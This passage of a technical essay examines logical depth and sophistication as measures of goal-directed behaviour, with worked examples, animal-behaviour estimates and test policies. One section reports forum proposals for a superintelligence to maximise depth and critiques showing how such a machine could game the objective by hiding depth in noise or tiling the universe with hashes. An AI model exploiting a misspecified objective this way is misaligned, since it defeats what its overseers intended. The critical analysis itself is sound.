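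Moving to infinite records would exclude the hash-chain policy, but it would also exclude the minimax player when its opponent is computable. An infinite sequence is deep in Bennett's strong sense if, at every significance level, the depth of its opening segments eventually exceeds every computable function of their length. Downey, MacInerney and Ng recall Bennett's proof that computable sequences are shallow under such a definition, as are sufficiently random ones. The hash chain is computable, and so are the minimax player's actions against a computable opponent.

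### The minimax player at noughts and crosses

Of the eight policies, only the minimax player has a depth that might reflect its purpose. Its game, noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), is small enough for exact counts. Play from an empty board can reach 5,478 positions, of which 4,520 are unfinished. The game tree has a separate node for every sequence of moves, giving 549,946 nodes including the empty board. Of these, 255,168 are finished games.

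A plain minimax search visits the entire tree before it makes the first move. Backward induction finds the best move for every position with less work. It starts with the finished positions, where the result is known, then evaluates the positions one move from the end, and so on back to the empty board. At each unfinished position it checks each legal move once, for a total of 16,167 checks, or fewer than four per entry in the table.

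The result is similar if the table lists histories instead of positions, as the definition of a policy requires. There are 294,778 unfinished sequences of moves, and a single pass through the tree finds the best reply to each, visiting fewer than two nodes per row. A full table for chess would take unimaginably long to compute, but it would still be shallow for its length, because writing it down would also take unimaginably long.

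A record of actual play contains far fewer moves, and each one may require a lot of computing. A single short game is still shallow, because a program that prints its moves is shorter than one that computes them. The first player in noughts and crosses makes at most five moves, with at most 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 squares to choose from. Given the opponent's moves, that leaves at most 945 possibilities, so ten bits are enough to specify the first player's moves, fewer than any minimax program needs. A record of a thousand games is shallow too, because a program can fill in the table once, in a fraction of a second, and look up every move after that.

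A long record of moves from a larger game may be deep. With 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ lines of play, but the program that searches them is hardly longer than the one for noughts and crosses. A list of several thousand moves played against varied opponents is much longer than that program. A fast program might play most of the moves correctly and list the exceptions, but that list also grows with the record.

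The record's depth depends on whether there is a shortcut for finding the moves. In Nim, players take turns to remove counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A full search takes exponential time, but a quick calculation with the binary digits of the heap sizes finds a winning move whenever one exists. A minimax player's record at Nim is therefore shallow, even though the player is trying to win, as in any other game.

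Depth also measures only computation that has left evidence in the object. Bennett distinguishes a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has occurred. The minimax player's code is short and therefore shallow. Bennett calls such objects "ambitious", because running them starts a long computation but they contain no evidence that anyone has run them.

### Depth as an objective for a superintelligence

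Some people have proposed logical depth as a measure of value. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal argue that organised complexity has intrinsic value, define it by logical depth, and derive three imperatives: to preserve, augment and recursively promote it. *Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that anyone programming an all-powerful machine should make it optimise logical depth relative to human history.

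The post describes the future universe by a string *u* and present-day humanity by a string *h*. D(*u*) is the depth of *u*, and D(*u*/*h*) is its depth for someone who already has *h*. The machine would maximise D(*u*/*h*)/D(*u*). The author hoped this would favour futures that build on humanity's history, and claimed that such a machine would at least not be an existential threat.

In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter replied that depth can hide in details that look like noise. Suppose Alice combines a deep message with a long random key, bit by bit, as in a one-time pad, and sends the result to Bob. The string is deep to anyone with the key, but Bob doesn't have it, so to him the string is random and therefore shallow. The machine could use a detailed blueprint of a human being as its key and write deep but worthless results into a human-shaped object, where they would look like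 noise to anyone without the blueprint. The object would then score highly without living anything like a human life.

The author replied that human history is deep, unlike a random key, but accepted that something was seriously wrong with the formula. Another commenter observed that a machine that counted smiling people in the street would also give the future we most want a high score, though not the highest.

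A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposed maximising D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*) instead. This rewards a universe that is hard to compute from scratch but easier to compute from humanity. One reply was that the machine would apply a hash function to *h* repeatedly and tile the universe with the result. The author objected that hashing once and tiling would not maximise the objective, because the universe would have only finite depth.

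But further computation after *h* would not improve the score. Suppose the machine produces *u* from *h* in *t* further steps, and can't reach *u* without going through *h*. Then D(*u*) is roughly D(*h*) + *t*, and D(*u*/*h*) is roughly *t*. The difference is about D(*h*) whatever the further computation is, so human history and a pointless chain of hashes get about the same score.

### Why depth is hard to establish

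No program can compute logical depth. If one could compute depth_s(*x*) for every string *x*, we could run all programs up to slightly more than the length of *x* for that many steps and pick the shortest that prints *x*. Its length would be within *s* bits of K(*x*). But the paradox that rules out computing K also rules out computing it to within a fixed margin.

Bennett notes that one can prove, with exponential effort, that a deep string is deep, but cannot prove that a shallow string is shallow. To prove that *x* has a depth of at least *d*, one takes any program for *x*, of length L bits, and runs every program of up to L + *s* bits for *d* − 1 steps. If none of them prints *x*, the depth is at least *d*, because every program that counts towards the depth is among those tested. With L = 5,000, there are more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ programs to run.

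A quicker proof would have to show that no faster program exists, and such proofs are rare. In 2012, Bennett pointed to the open question of whether P equals PSPACE, or whether every problem that a computer can solve with modest memory can also be solved in modest time. Until someone settles this question, Bennett wrote, nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. If cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, one can show that some processes produce deep objects efficiently. The conclusion about the hash-chain policy also depends on a cryptographic assumption.

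Proving that a string is shallow requires showing that some fast program for it is nearly the shortest, but there is no general way to rule out a much shorter one. So an observer who knows only a fast program for a record can never be sure that the record is shallow. For the hash-chain policy, a program that prints the actions seems to be the shortest available until someone finds the seed. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if finding a nearly shortest program for it is computationally hard.

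The running time also depends on the machine. Antunes, Costa and colleagues state that changing the universal machine multiplies a program's running time by at most a logarithmic factor. This holds for standard Turing machines, which can simulate each other efficiently, but not for every universal machine. For example, if we add an instruction that performs a million hashes in one step, the hash-chain policy's record becomes shallow.

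Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues obtain a more stable scale by replacing a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long. Switching between machines that always read their whole input then changes the depth and the significance level by at most a constant. But the scale is extremely coarse. A program that loops a trillion times needs only a few dozen bits, so a thermostat and a long search could get nearly the same value.

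Another approach is to restrict the programs. Doty and Moser define one version of depth for finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and another for computations that run in polynomial time. In both versions, trivial and random infinite sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds. Researchers have also quantified the depth of finite records of ant, fly and rat behaviour.

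## Estimates of logical depth from ant, fly and rat behaviour

No program can compute logical depth, but an observer can try to estimate it. In *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) estimated the logical depth of choices that ants, fruit flies and rats had made in earlier experiments. They treat depth as a sign of how much computation an animal puts into its behaviour. There are two ways to estimate depth, and both replace the shortest program with something easier to find.

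### Decompression time

A compressed file is a rough substitute for the shortest program, so its decompression time is a rough substitute for that program's running time. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) saved 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 × 600 pixels as PNG files and shrank the files further with two optimising programs. They then timed the decompression of each file at least 30 times, shuffling the order of the pictures to average out interference from other processes. Pictures of microprocessors, faces and cities took longest to decompress, while random noise and plain colours were among the fastest, as expected of a measure of structure.

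However, the slowest picture took only 2.46 times as long to decompress as the fastest, although the largest compressed file was about 160 times the size of the smallest. A PNG decompressor mostly copies earlier stretches of data and looks up code words, so it can't run for much longer than it takes to write out the picture. It would process the output of the hash-chain policy in the same way as noise. Depth is the least running time among nearly shortest programs, so a file's decompression time is an upper bound on depth if the file is nearly as short as possible, and isn't a bound if the file is much longer. The 2010 paper calls decompression time a lower bound on depth, which isn't generally true.

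Compressors are also useless for very short records. The program Compress turns 12 of the 15 ant records, which are two to six letters long, into 64-byte files.

### The coding theorem method

The second method relies on Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which links Kolmogorov complexity to Q(*x*), the probability that a universal machine running a coin-tossed program outputs *x*:

K(*x*) = log₂ (1/Q(*x*)), up to a constant.

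Coin tosses are more likely to produce a short program than a long one, so strings with short programs appear more often as outputs. One can therefore estimate a string's complexity by running many programs and counting how often they output it.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, counted the outputs of small Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells. At each step it reads a cell, writes a 0 or a 1, moves left or right, and enters one of a fixed number of internal states. There are about 26.6 trillion such machines with five states. The researchers used symmetries to skip nearly two-thirds of them. They started the rest on a blank tape and stopped any still running after 500 steps. The machines that halted produced 99,608 different strings, with estimated complexities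 from 2.5 bits for a single digit to 39 bits for the rarest strings.

For each string, they searched a sample of 2.8 trillion machines for the one that printed it with the fewest instructions. The estimated depth is that machine's running time, or the shortest running time if several machines tied. This estimate omits the significance level in Bennett's definition, so a machine that is one instruction longer doesn't count, even if it is far faster.

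The limit of 500 steps is also a problem. Some five-state machines run for 47,176,870 steps before halting. Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran 12.3 billion random machines for up to 5,000 steps and found only 50 that halted after step 500. That is a good reason to ignore slow machines when counting outputs, but not when measuring depth, which is about these rare cases.

In one of their examples, the irregular string 0011110001011 has the highest estimated complexity but takes only 29 steps, which agrees with the theory. In another, a string of 41 alternating ones and zeros takes 441 steps, more than all but 710 of the strings in the sample. This string is shallow by Bennett's definition, because a short loop prints it. But a five-state machine needs more than ten steps per letter to print it, so an agent that simply alternated between left and right would appear deep.

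Zenil and colleagues report that, for strings of up to 12 letters, estimated depth is low at both ends of the complexity scale. Their fitted curve, 14.76 + 0.0077*x* − 0.00000064*x*², peaks at about *x* = 6,000. No estimated complexity is near 6,000 bits, so *x* is presumably a string's rank among the 8,190 strings of up to 12 letters. If so, the curve rises from about 15 to 38 and then falls only to 35, so the most complex strings hardly count as shallow.

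### The dispute over small machines

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects that the constant in the coding theorem is far larger than the estimates. The estimated complexities of the ant records are between 3 and 8 bits, but Vitányi puts the constant at much more than 100 bits because the theorem's proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code. Vitányi also found that a formula in a related paper gives probabilities that add up to infinity, when their sum should be at most one. Vitányi concludes that the method is "only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

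Replying in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) agrees that there is no proof that the method keeps the constant under control, or even that the invariance theorem applies. Zenil defends the method on empirical grounds. The most frequent strings came out in much the same order when researchers replaced the Turing machines with quite different models, such as cellular automata (rows of cells that all update by one local rule). Zenil adds that file compressors, which Vitányi has long used, also have an unknown constant and detect only repetition. Vitányi justifies using compressors by assuming that natural data contain mainly the regularities that a good compressor finds, and nothing like the digits of π.

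The agreement between models is evidence that the ranking of the simplest strings does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But Zenil also reports that the machines' outputs are ordered by length, with a single exception, so the models may agree largely because they all produce short strings more often. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which presents the method to psychologists, accepts that different machines can rank short strings differently and treats the estimate as a kind of average over many machines. The comparisons between models also cover only how often strings appear, so they don't show that running times agree, which an estimate of depth requires.

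### Cutting long records into blocks

The coding theorem method covers all strings of up to 12 letters and only some longer ones. Adding a sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* considers a substantial improvement unlikely with the technology of its time. For longer records, researchers use the block decomposition method, which cuts the record into short blocks and adds up their estimated complexities:

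estimate for *x* = Σ (estimated complexity of block *b* + log₂ *n*_b),

where the sum includes each different block once and *n*_b is the number of times that block occurs. For example, if we cut a record of AB repeated twelve times into two blocks of 12 letters, the blocks are identical. The estimate is the complexity of one block plus 1 bit for the repetition. If the two blocks differ, the estimate is the sum of their complexities.

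Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, acknowledge that when the method loses accuracy, it performs like Shannon entropy. The published version adds that the error accumulates as the string lengthens, and that the worst case is when different blocks share information. The formula also ignores the order of the blocks, so shuffling them doesn't change the estimate.

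This matters a lot for depth, because a long computation may show up only in how distant parts of a record are related. The hash-chain policy's actions take billions of hashes to produce, but any 12 of them look like coin tosses. An observer who estimated depth block by block would give this policy about the same depth as the coin-flipper. That removes logical depth's worst false positive, but only because the estimate misses the computation altogether.

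### Ants: depth as the length of the route

The ant data come from experiments by the biologist Zhanna Reznikova. A scout ant found syrup at the end of a maze with two to six forks, returned to its team, and apparently told the others which way to turn. Ants that had contact with a successful scout found the food 10 to 15 times faster than ants that had not. Reznikova observed that scouts spent longer communicating irregular routes than regular ones. Zenil calls the experiment controversial, and the 2023 study takes its measurements as given.

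Zenil and colleagues report that, across 15 routes, the time a scout spent with its team had a correlation of 0.82 with estimated Kolmogorov complexity, 0.75 with estimated depth and 0.62 with entropy. The table below shows their figures for the seven routes with six turns, where 0 is a right turn and 1 is a left turn.

| Route | Mean time (seconds) | Estimated complexity (bits) | Estimated depth |
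|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 111111 | 90 | 5 | 7 |
| 101010 | 130 | 8 | 7 |
| 010101 | 135 | 8 | 7 |
| 010001 | 180 | 8 | 7 |
| 101101 | 200 | 8 | 7 |
| 001000 | 220 | 7 | 7 |

The depth is the same in every row, although the slowest message took two and a half times as long as the fastest. The other eight routes follow the same pattern. In this data set, a route's estimated depth always equals its length in turns, which ranges from two to five.

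Soler-Toscano and colleagues found that every string of up to five letters needs exactly as many instructions as it has letters. The machine uses one state to print each letter and then halts, so its running time must also equal the string's length. A five-state machine has too few states to print six letters this way, so it has to take extra steps.

The correlation between a route's length and the scout's time is 0.64. The correlation between depth and time, calculated from the published table, is also 0.64, or 0.68 using the logarithm of time, rather than the reported 0.75. Either way, the depth estimate adds nothing beyond the number of turns.

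Estimated complexity does better, with a reported correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the time and a correlation of 0.77 with the time itself. The latter is still about 0.6 after controlling for route length. In the table, this comes from the gap between the two constant routes and the rest. The estimate does not separate alternating routes from irregular ones, although the scouts took much longer over the irregular ones.

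Even a perfect estimate of logical depth would be little evidence of the ants' goals. The ants were after syrup in all 15 cases, and the string of turns describes the route the experimenters chose by placing the food at random.

### Flies: the deepest record had the least to respond to

Alexander Maye and colleagues tethered fruit flies inside a cylindrical flight simulator and recorded their attempts to turn left or right for up to 30 minutes, collecting about 38,000 data points per recording. Six flies saw a blank white wall, and their turning had no effect on the view. Another 18 could steer by a single black stripe, and 13 could rotate a wall with a uniform pattern of dashes.

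Zenil and colleagues found that the flies facing the blank wall had the highest median depth and the lowest estimated complexity relative to randomness. The behaviour of the other two groups was closer to the output of a pseudo-random number generator. Maye and colleagues had concluded that flies without stimuli do not turn at random, and the new complexity estimates support that conclusion. Zenil and colleagues also suggest that these flies were working harder to find a useful strategy and perhaps seeking feedback about where they were.

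That interpretation depends on the depth estimate, which can be high for a simple habit such as alternating between left and right. A fly might fall into repetitive turning because nothing interrupts it. The estimates also leave out what the flies saw. In the other two groups, the view changed with each turn, so some turns that look irregular on their own may have been direct responses to the view.

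Depth was highest in the flies that could not affect their surroundings at all. If depth indicated goal-directed steering, one might expect it to be highest in the flies with a stripe, which they could use as a landmark to fly straight. Nobody knows what the flies were trying to do, so this result neither supports nor refutes depth as a sign of goals.

### Rats: random choices in pursuit of a reward

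The rats' goal is much clearer. In an experiment by Gowan Tervo and colleagues, a rat chose between two holes while a computer tried to predict its choice. If the prediction was wrong, the rat received a droplet as a reward. The rat is therefore like the matching-pennies player, except that it wins when the choices differ.

Twelve rats faced each of three computer opponents. The first reacted only to statistically significant biases in the rat's choices, taking up to three previous steps into account. The second reacted to any bias, however slight. The third used machine learning to combine many weak patterns into one strong prediction.

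The rats needed about 100 to 300 trials to find a simple pattern that beat the first opponent, such as repeating left-right-right. They took longer against the second. Most never settled on a pattern against the third and kept choosing almost at random. Tervo and colleagues also recorded activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in decisions, and concluded that the rats gave up trying to outwit the third opponent and switched to a random mode.

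The complexity of the rats' choices was lowest against the first opponent and highest against the third. Depth was highest against the second and fell against the third. Zenil and colleagues take this as confirmation, since random behaviour should be shallow. But they also argue that a rat imitating randomness has to keep track of its recent choices to avoid repeating itself, and that this extra computation raises its depth. If a fall in depth shows that the rats had stopped computing, and a rise would have shown that they were computing harder, the measurement can't test either idea.

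Zenil and colleagues also report that the depth of a rat's choices always ends up matching its opponent's. Part of this match may be automatic, because they reconstruct the opponent's predictions from the rat's choices and rewards. During a rat's long winning streak, every prediction is wrong, so the opponent's sequence is the rat's with 0s and 1s swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the estimated depth, because the method treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

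The rats sought the same droplet reward against every opponent. The depth of their choices changed with how hard the opponent was to predict and evade, and choosing at random was a sensible way to pursue the reward against the strongest one. Low depth therefore did not mean that these rats lacked a goal.

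## Sophistication: the length of the structured part of a description

Sophistication measures how much of a short description consists of a rule, whereas logical depth measures how long the description takes to run. Koppel and the French biophysicist Henri Atlan developed sophistication in the late 1980s because they wanted a measure that gives noise a value near zero.

### Separating the rule from the data

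Atlan (1993), in *Projet et signification dans des réseaux d’automates*, illustrates the idea with a string of 18 digits:

001111000000110011

The string 001111000000110011 is 011000101 with each digit written twice, so it can be described in two parts. The program "double each digit" is the structured part, and the nine digits of 011000101 are the data. The program defines an infinite class of strings with the same structure, and the data specify one of them.

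With only 18 digits, the two-part description saves nothing. But suppose someone tosses a coin 5,000 times and writes down every result twice. The shortest description of the resulting 10,000 digits has about 5,050 bits, say 50 for the program that repeats each digit and 5,000 for the tosses. The sophistication of the sequence is the length of the program alone, about 50 bits.

In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes and colleagues define the sophistication of a string *x* at significance level *c* as follows:

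soph_c(*x*) = the least length of a program *p* such that

- U(*p*, *d*) = *x* for some data *d*,
- the lengths of *p* and *d* add up to at most K(*x*) + *c*, and
- U(*p*, *e*) halts for every possible input *e*.

Sophistication is low for both completely regular and completely random records. A constant record has a very short description, so the program part *p* must be short too. For a record of coin tosses, *p* can be the instruction "copy the data", which Atlan calls PRINT, and the data part *d* is the record itself.

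The third condition requires the model to be a total function, one that gives an output for every input. Without this condition, *p* could be an interpreter that runs whatever program the data contains, and *d* could be the shortest program for *x*. The total would exceed K(*x*) only by the length of the interpreter, so every string would have the same small sophistication. The condition excludes such an interpreter, which is not total because some programs run forever. However, the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity relies on a universal machine, and Antunes (2002) points out in *Useful Information* that no total function can be universal, so there is no such theorem for sophistication.

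Atlan explains the role of *c* with the string ABCABCABCABC. Its structure is clearly repetition, but printing it directly takes a shorter description than a program that repeats ABC. Atlan suggests that *c* provides a margin within which the slightly longer description can count. However, the formula selects the shortest program that qualifies, and a larger *c* only adds candidates without excluding the print program, so widening the margin can never cause the repeating program to be selected. Repetition starts to count only when the string is so long that printing it directly takes over *c* bits more than the shortest description, so a short behaviour record has almost no sophistication, whatever produced it.

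### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov had already proposed a similar separation at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, as *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) recounts. His models are finite sets of strings. If a set S contains *x*, one can describe *x* by describing S and then giving the position of *x* in a list of S's members. The position takes log₂ |S| bits. For the doubled coin tosses, S is the set of all strings of 10,000 digits in which every digit occurs twice in a row. It has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ members, so the position takes 5,000 bits.

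The structure function gives the size of the smallest set containing *x* that one can describe in *i* bits:

h(*i*) = the minimum of log₂ |S| over all sets S that contain *x* and have K(S) ≤ *i*.

On a graph of h(*i*) against *i*, the curve for a string *x* of *n* digits starts at a height of about *n*, because a few bits are enough to describe the set of all strings of that length. It reaches zero by *i* = K(*x*), because that many bits are enough to describe the set that contains only *x*. The curve can't drop below the line *i* + h(*i*) = K(*x*), since that would give a description of *x* shorter than the shortest one. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) calls this the sufficiency line. Once the curve reaches the line, it stays close to it, and each extra bit in the model saves only one bit of data. The sophistication of *x* is the value of *i* at which the curve first comes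 close to the line.

Strings of 10,000 digits can have very different curves.

- For coin tosses, the curve starts on the sufficiency line and slopes down steadily to zero at *i* = 10,000. The sophistication is about zero.
- For a constant string, the curve plunges from 10,000 to zero within the first few dozen bits.
- For the doubled coin tosses, it drops from 10,000 to 5,000 at about *i* = 50 and then slopes down to zero at about *i* = 5,050.
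- For a highly sophisticated string, it stays well above the line until *i* is in the thousands, and only then drops to it.

The data part of the description has to give the string's plain position in the list. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* shows that if this part is also compressed, a fair coin can count as a good model for a string that is extremely untypical of fair coins. For example, a string of ten thousand zeros has the very short description "the first string in the list".

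Models can also be total functions, as in the formula above, or probability distributions. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) defends the method by citing proofs that all three kinds of model lead to nearly the same curve, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. It also makes little difference whether one looks for the shortest total description, the smallest set, or the set of which *x* is most typical.

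### Does the program part state a goal?

Koppel wrote that sophistication formalises the "amount of planning" that went into a string. The minimax player plans more, in the everyday sense, than any other test policy, since it searches every line of play before it moves, but its program is short. If sophistication measures planning, it measures the length of the plan rather than the work needed to make it.

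In a 2002 thesis, Antunes rejects Koppel's proof that sophistication is equivalent to logical depth for infinite strings. The counterexample is a sequence that records whether each program halts with output 0 when given its own number as input. The first *n* digits of this sequence have a sophistication of at most about log *n*, but their depth must be very high. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes and colleagues nevertheless cite Koppel's result as proved for a special definition of depth that also requires total functions.

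Atlan made a more direct connection to purpose. The parts of a designed machine have meaning because of what the machine is for. An instruction in a computer program, for example, makes sense only by what it contributes to the program's task. Computer scientists can leave meaning out of their theory of complexity because the programmer supplies the task. Biologists don't know in advance what a natural object is for, or whether it is for anything. Atlan therefore wanted to find meaning in the description itself, and argued that the program part makes a goal explicit while the data only specify one instance.

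However, a regularity does not have to be a goal. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a series of astronomical observations. The program part contains the law of gravity and the parameters of the observations, and the data part contains the measurement errors. The program part is the meaningful information in the record, but planets do not pursue goals.

When an agent has a goal, the goal may end up in the data part of the description. The model for a thermostat's record is "heat whenever the reading is below *d*", where *d* is the set point, and the model for a robot crossing a maze is "take the shortest path to square *d*", where *d* is the target square. In both cases *d* is data. Moving the target out of the program shortens the program and barely changes the total length, so the definition selects the shorter program. The program then describes a skill that many agents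 share, and the data specify this agent's goal.

Atlan's discussion of DNA shows how much depends on what is treated as program and what as data. Biologists often call DNA a program that the cell executes. Atlan and Koppel suggested that DNA could instead be data, with the cell's network of chemical reactions as the program that processes it. Atlan regarded both descriptions as metaphors and thought the truth probably lies between them.

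### Infinite sophistication and self-set goals

Atlan distinguished between weak and strong self-organisation in machines. In the weak sense, a machine learns to perform a task chosen by its designer, as when a neural network organises its own connections to recognise handwritten letters. In the strong sense, the task itself emerges from the machine's activity.

Atlan's example of the strong sense is a network of a few hundred simple units. Each unit is on or off and computes its next state from the states of two neighbours, using a rule chosen at random. After a few dozen steps, the network settles into a pattern of fixed and oscillating units. The researchers then forced one unit to follow a sequence of their choice. Certain sequences stopped another unit from oscillating, and these all fitted a template such as 00\*1\*01\*1\*0, where each asterisk can be 0 or 1. The network thus distinguished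 a class of sequences without being programmed to do so. Atlan conceded that calling this "recognition" is an observer's interpretation.

Atlan then added memory to explain intentions. Suppose an ape happens to change the shape of a bone and then uses it to make a hole in the ground. The ape's brain stores the whole sequence of states that led to this result. Later, when the ape sees a hole, it recalls the end of the sequence by association, and the earlier steps with it. When the ape repeats those steps, it seems to act for the sake of a future hole, although it is relying only on a memory of past causes and effects. This requires a network that can observe itself, which Atlan said nobody yet knew how to model.

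Atlan proposed infinite sophistication to describe the most developed form of intention. Infinite sequences usually have finite sophistication, and an infinite sequence of coin tosses has zero sophistication even though its Kolmogorov complexity is infinite. Atlan imagined evolving objects for which no finite program part is enough, so that each newly discovered part changes the meaning of the whole. No program could generate such an object, but it would not be random either. He thought this might explain people's seemingly unlimited ability to find new meanings in things, and that the sequences of states in human brains might have practically infinite sophistication. If engineers could build machines whose behaviour had the same property, one could ask whether the machines experience intentions as we do. Atlan presented these ideas as a research project rather than a result.

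Infinite sophistication would be useless as a test, because the sophistication of a finite record can't exceed its length by more than a constant. Atlan hoped to build machines from partly random networks, and these probably couldn't have infinite sophistication. If a network follows fixed rules and receives random inputs, its rules can serve as the model and the random part of its behaviour as data, so its sophistication is almost certainly finite.

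In *The emergence of goals in a self-organizing network* (2007), Louzoun and Atlan returned to self-set goals with what they call a "non-mentalist model of intentional actions", which does not start from mental states. A later chapter, *Emergence of Intentional Procedures in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2010), uses neural networks to study the conditions under which a network could set its own goals and achieve them.

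Models of this kind can support the view that a goal needs no designer, but they do not support using sophistication to detect goals. In Atlan's story of the ape, the hole becomes a goal because the memory of it triggers the procedure, and this would be true however long the procedure was. Replaying a stored procedure is also weak evidence of goal-directedness, which involves pursuing a goal across varied circumstances. An ape that repeats the same movements on a bone of a different shape may end up with a useless tool. Atlan identified a different missing ability, that of giving procedures new meanings when unforeseen circumstances disrupt and change them.

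### The eight test policies

The table below gives a two-part description of a record of 10,000 actions for each test policy, with the observations supplied.

| Policy | Built-in goal | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | always take action A | none |
| Random table | no | copy the data | 10,000 bits |
| Coin-flipper | no | copy the data | 10,000 bits |
| Thermostat | yes | heat if the reading is below the number in the data | the set point |
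| Minimax player | yes | search the game and play the best move | none |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | turn the way the signal pointed | none |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | copy the data | 10,000 bits |
| Hash-chain policy | no | hash a million times before each action | the 256-bit seed |

All eight models are short. The results for the full tables of actions are similar, since each model needs only an additional loop over the histories.

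The goal-directed policies score low because sophistication can't exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant. This bound holds for every *x*, since a program that contains the shortest description of *x*, ignores its input and prints *x* is always an admissible model. Campolo argued that a policy that pursues a simple goal in a known environment has a short description. If so, its sophistication is also low, close to that of the constant policy.

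The minimax player and the hash-chain policy probably have the longest models in the table. With the figures assumed earlier, the hash-chain program takes 5,000 bits including its seed, which leaves 4,744 bits for the model. But most of this length comes from defining the hash function, and much of the minimax player's model comes from the rules of the game. Many translators between programming languages are also at least as long as the difference between a 50-bit model and a 5,000-bit one, so a different choice of language could reverse the order.

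Giving an agent more knowledge doesn't necessarily increase the sophistication of its behaviour. A robot that opens 1,000 doors needs 10,000 bits of door codes, and the record of its behaviour is as complex as that list. However, the model in the record's description can be "enter the code that the data give for this door", which is short. The codes then count as accidental information, although the robot would fail without them.

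Some strings have a sophistication close to their length. In 1982 Kolmogorov asked whether there are objects whose simplest adequate model is about as complex as the object itself, and Antunes's thesis gives a short proof that there are. Consider all models that are somewhat shorter than *n* bits and halt on every input of the relevant lengths, and let T be the longest time any of them takes on such an input. Let *z* be the first string of *n* digits that none of these models can produce within time T when the model and its data total less than *n* − *c* bits. *z* can be computed from *n* and the slowest model, so K(*z*) is less than *n* − 2*c*. If *z* had a sophistication below about *n* − 2 log *n* − 2*c*, one of these models would produce it from a description of fewer than *n* − *c* bits. That model would finish within time T, which contradicts the choice of *z*.

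Antunes and colleagues note that strings of this kind encode which shorter programs halt, and that researchers believe they can't occur with high probability in a statistical experiment. They are therefore not a plausible record of an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent has a goal.

An observer would also have trouble estimating sophistication. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* notes that a program can approach the structure function from above. Finding the sophistication also requires knowing K(*x*), because without it one can't tell which descriptions are nearly as short as possible. For the hash-chain policy, an observer without the seed would find no better model than "copy the data" and would estimate the sophistication at almost zero. If the observer then found the seed and the program, the estimate would rise to several thousand bits.

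### Instability under changes of the significance level

The value of *c* can matter enormously. Antunes and colleagues prove that there is a constant *e* such that, for every large *c*, infinitely many strings *x* satisfy

soph_c(*x*) − soph_(c + e log c)(*x*) ≥ ¾ × the length of *x*.

The increase in the significance level depends only on *c*, not on the length of the strings. A slightly larger increase can bring the fraction as close to 1 as one likes.

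"Antistochastic" strings, which Bédard discusses, show how such a collapse happens. An antistochastic string of 10,000 digits with a Kolmogorov complexity of 9,000 bits has essentially only two useful descriptions. One lists all 10,000 digits, and the other uses a 9,000-bit model that specifies the string completely. The list is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest description, so the sophistication is about 9,000 when *c* is a little below 1,000 and close to zero when *c* is a little above it. Milovanov discovered that any 1,000 erased digits of such a string can be recovered from the rest, given a small amount of extra information that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

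Antunes and colleagues conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of *c* rather than a single number. One could compare whole curves, but a test for goal-directed behaviour would then need a rule for deciding which curves indicate a goal.

Antunes had earlier proposed a way to avoid choosing *c*. The coarse sophistication of *x* is the minimum, over all total models *p* and data *d* that produce *x*, of

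2|*p*| + |*d*| − K(*x*).

Coarse sophistication is the length of the model plus the number of bits by which the whole description exceeds the shortest one. Vitányi suggested interpreting it in terms of levels of detail. A painting has regularities in its image and in its brushstrokes, and ordinary sophistication includes both. Coarse sophistication allows a model that describes only the image, if this saves more bits in the model than it adds to the whole description. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes coarse sophistication as the more robust measure. But Antunes and colleagues report the objection that its value can also change drastically with a small change in the weight given to the excess bits. Using coarse sophistication makes no difference for the test policies, because each already has a short model in a nearly shortest description.

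### Underfitting and overfitting

The choice of universal machine is another problem. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) use "sophistication" for all measures that separate structure from noise in this way. They conclude that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively.

In the annotated slides *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans first deal with an easier case. Some definitions take the shortest program for *x*, which encodes a machine followed by its input, and count the bits that encode the machine. But a universal machine may use a very wasteful code. For example, it could number all the machines and require such a long row of zeros to select each one that the code for even a fairly simple machine would not fit in the observable universe. Kolmogorov complexity would hardly change, because a program can select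 a more efficient universal machine once and use that machine's code from then on. However, the length of the first part of the program would become meaningless. Measuring a model by the length of its shortest description solves this problem, because changing the universal machine then alters the model's length by at most a constant.

Even a constant can have large effects, though, because the significance level is a sharp cut-off. A shift of a few bits can add a model to the set of admissible descriptions or remove it. Bloem and colleagues show that this can go wrong in two opposite ways.

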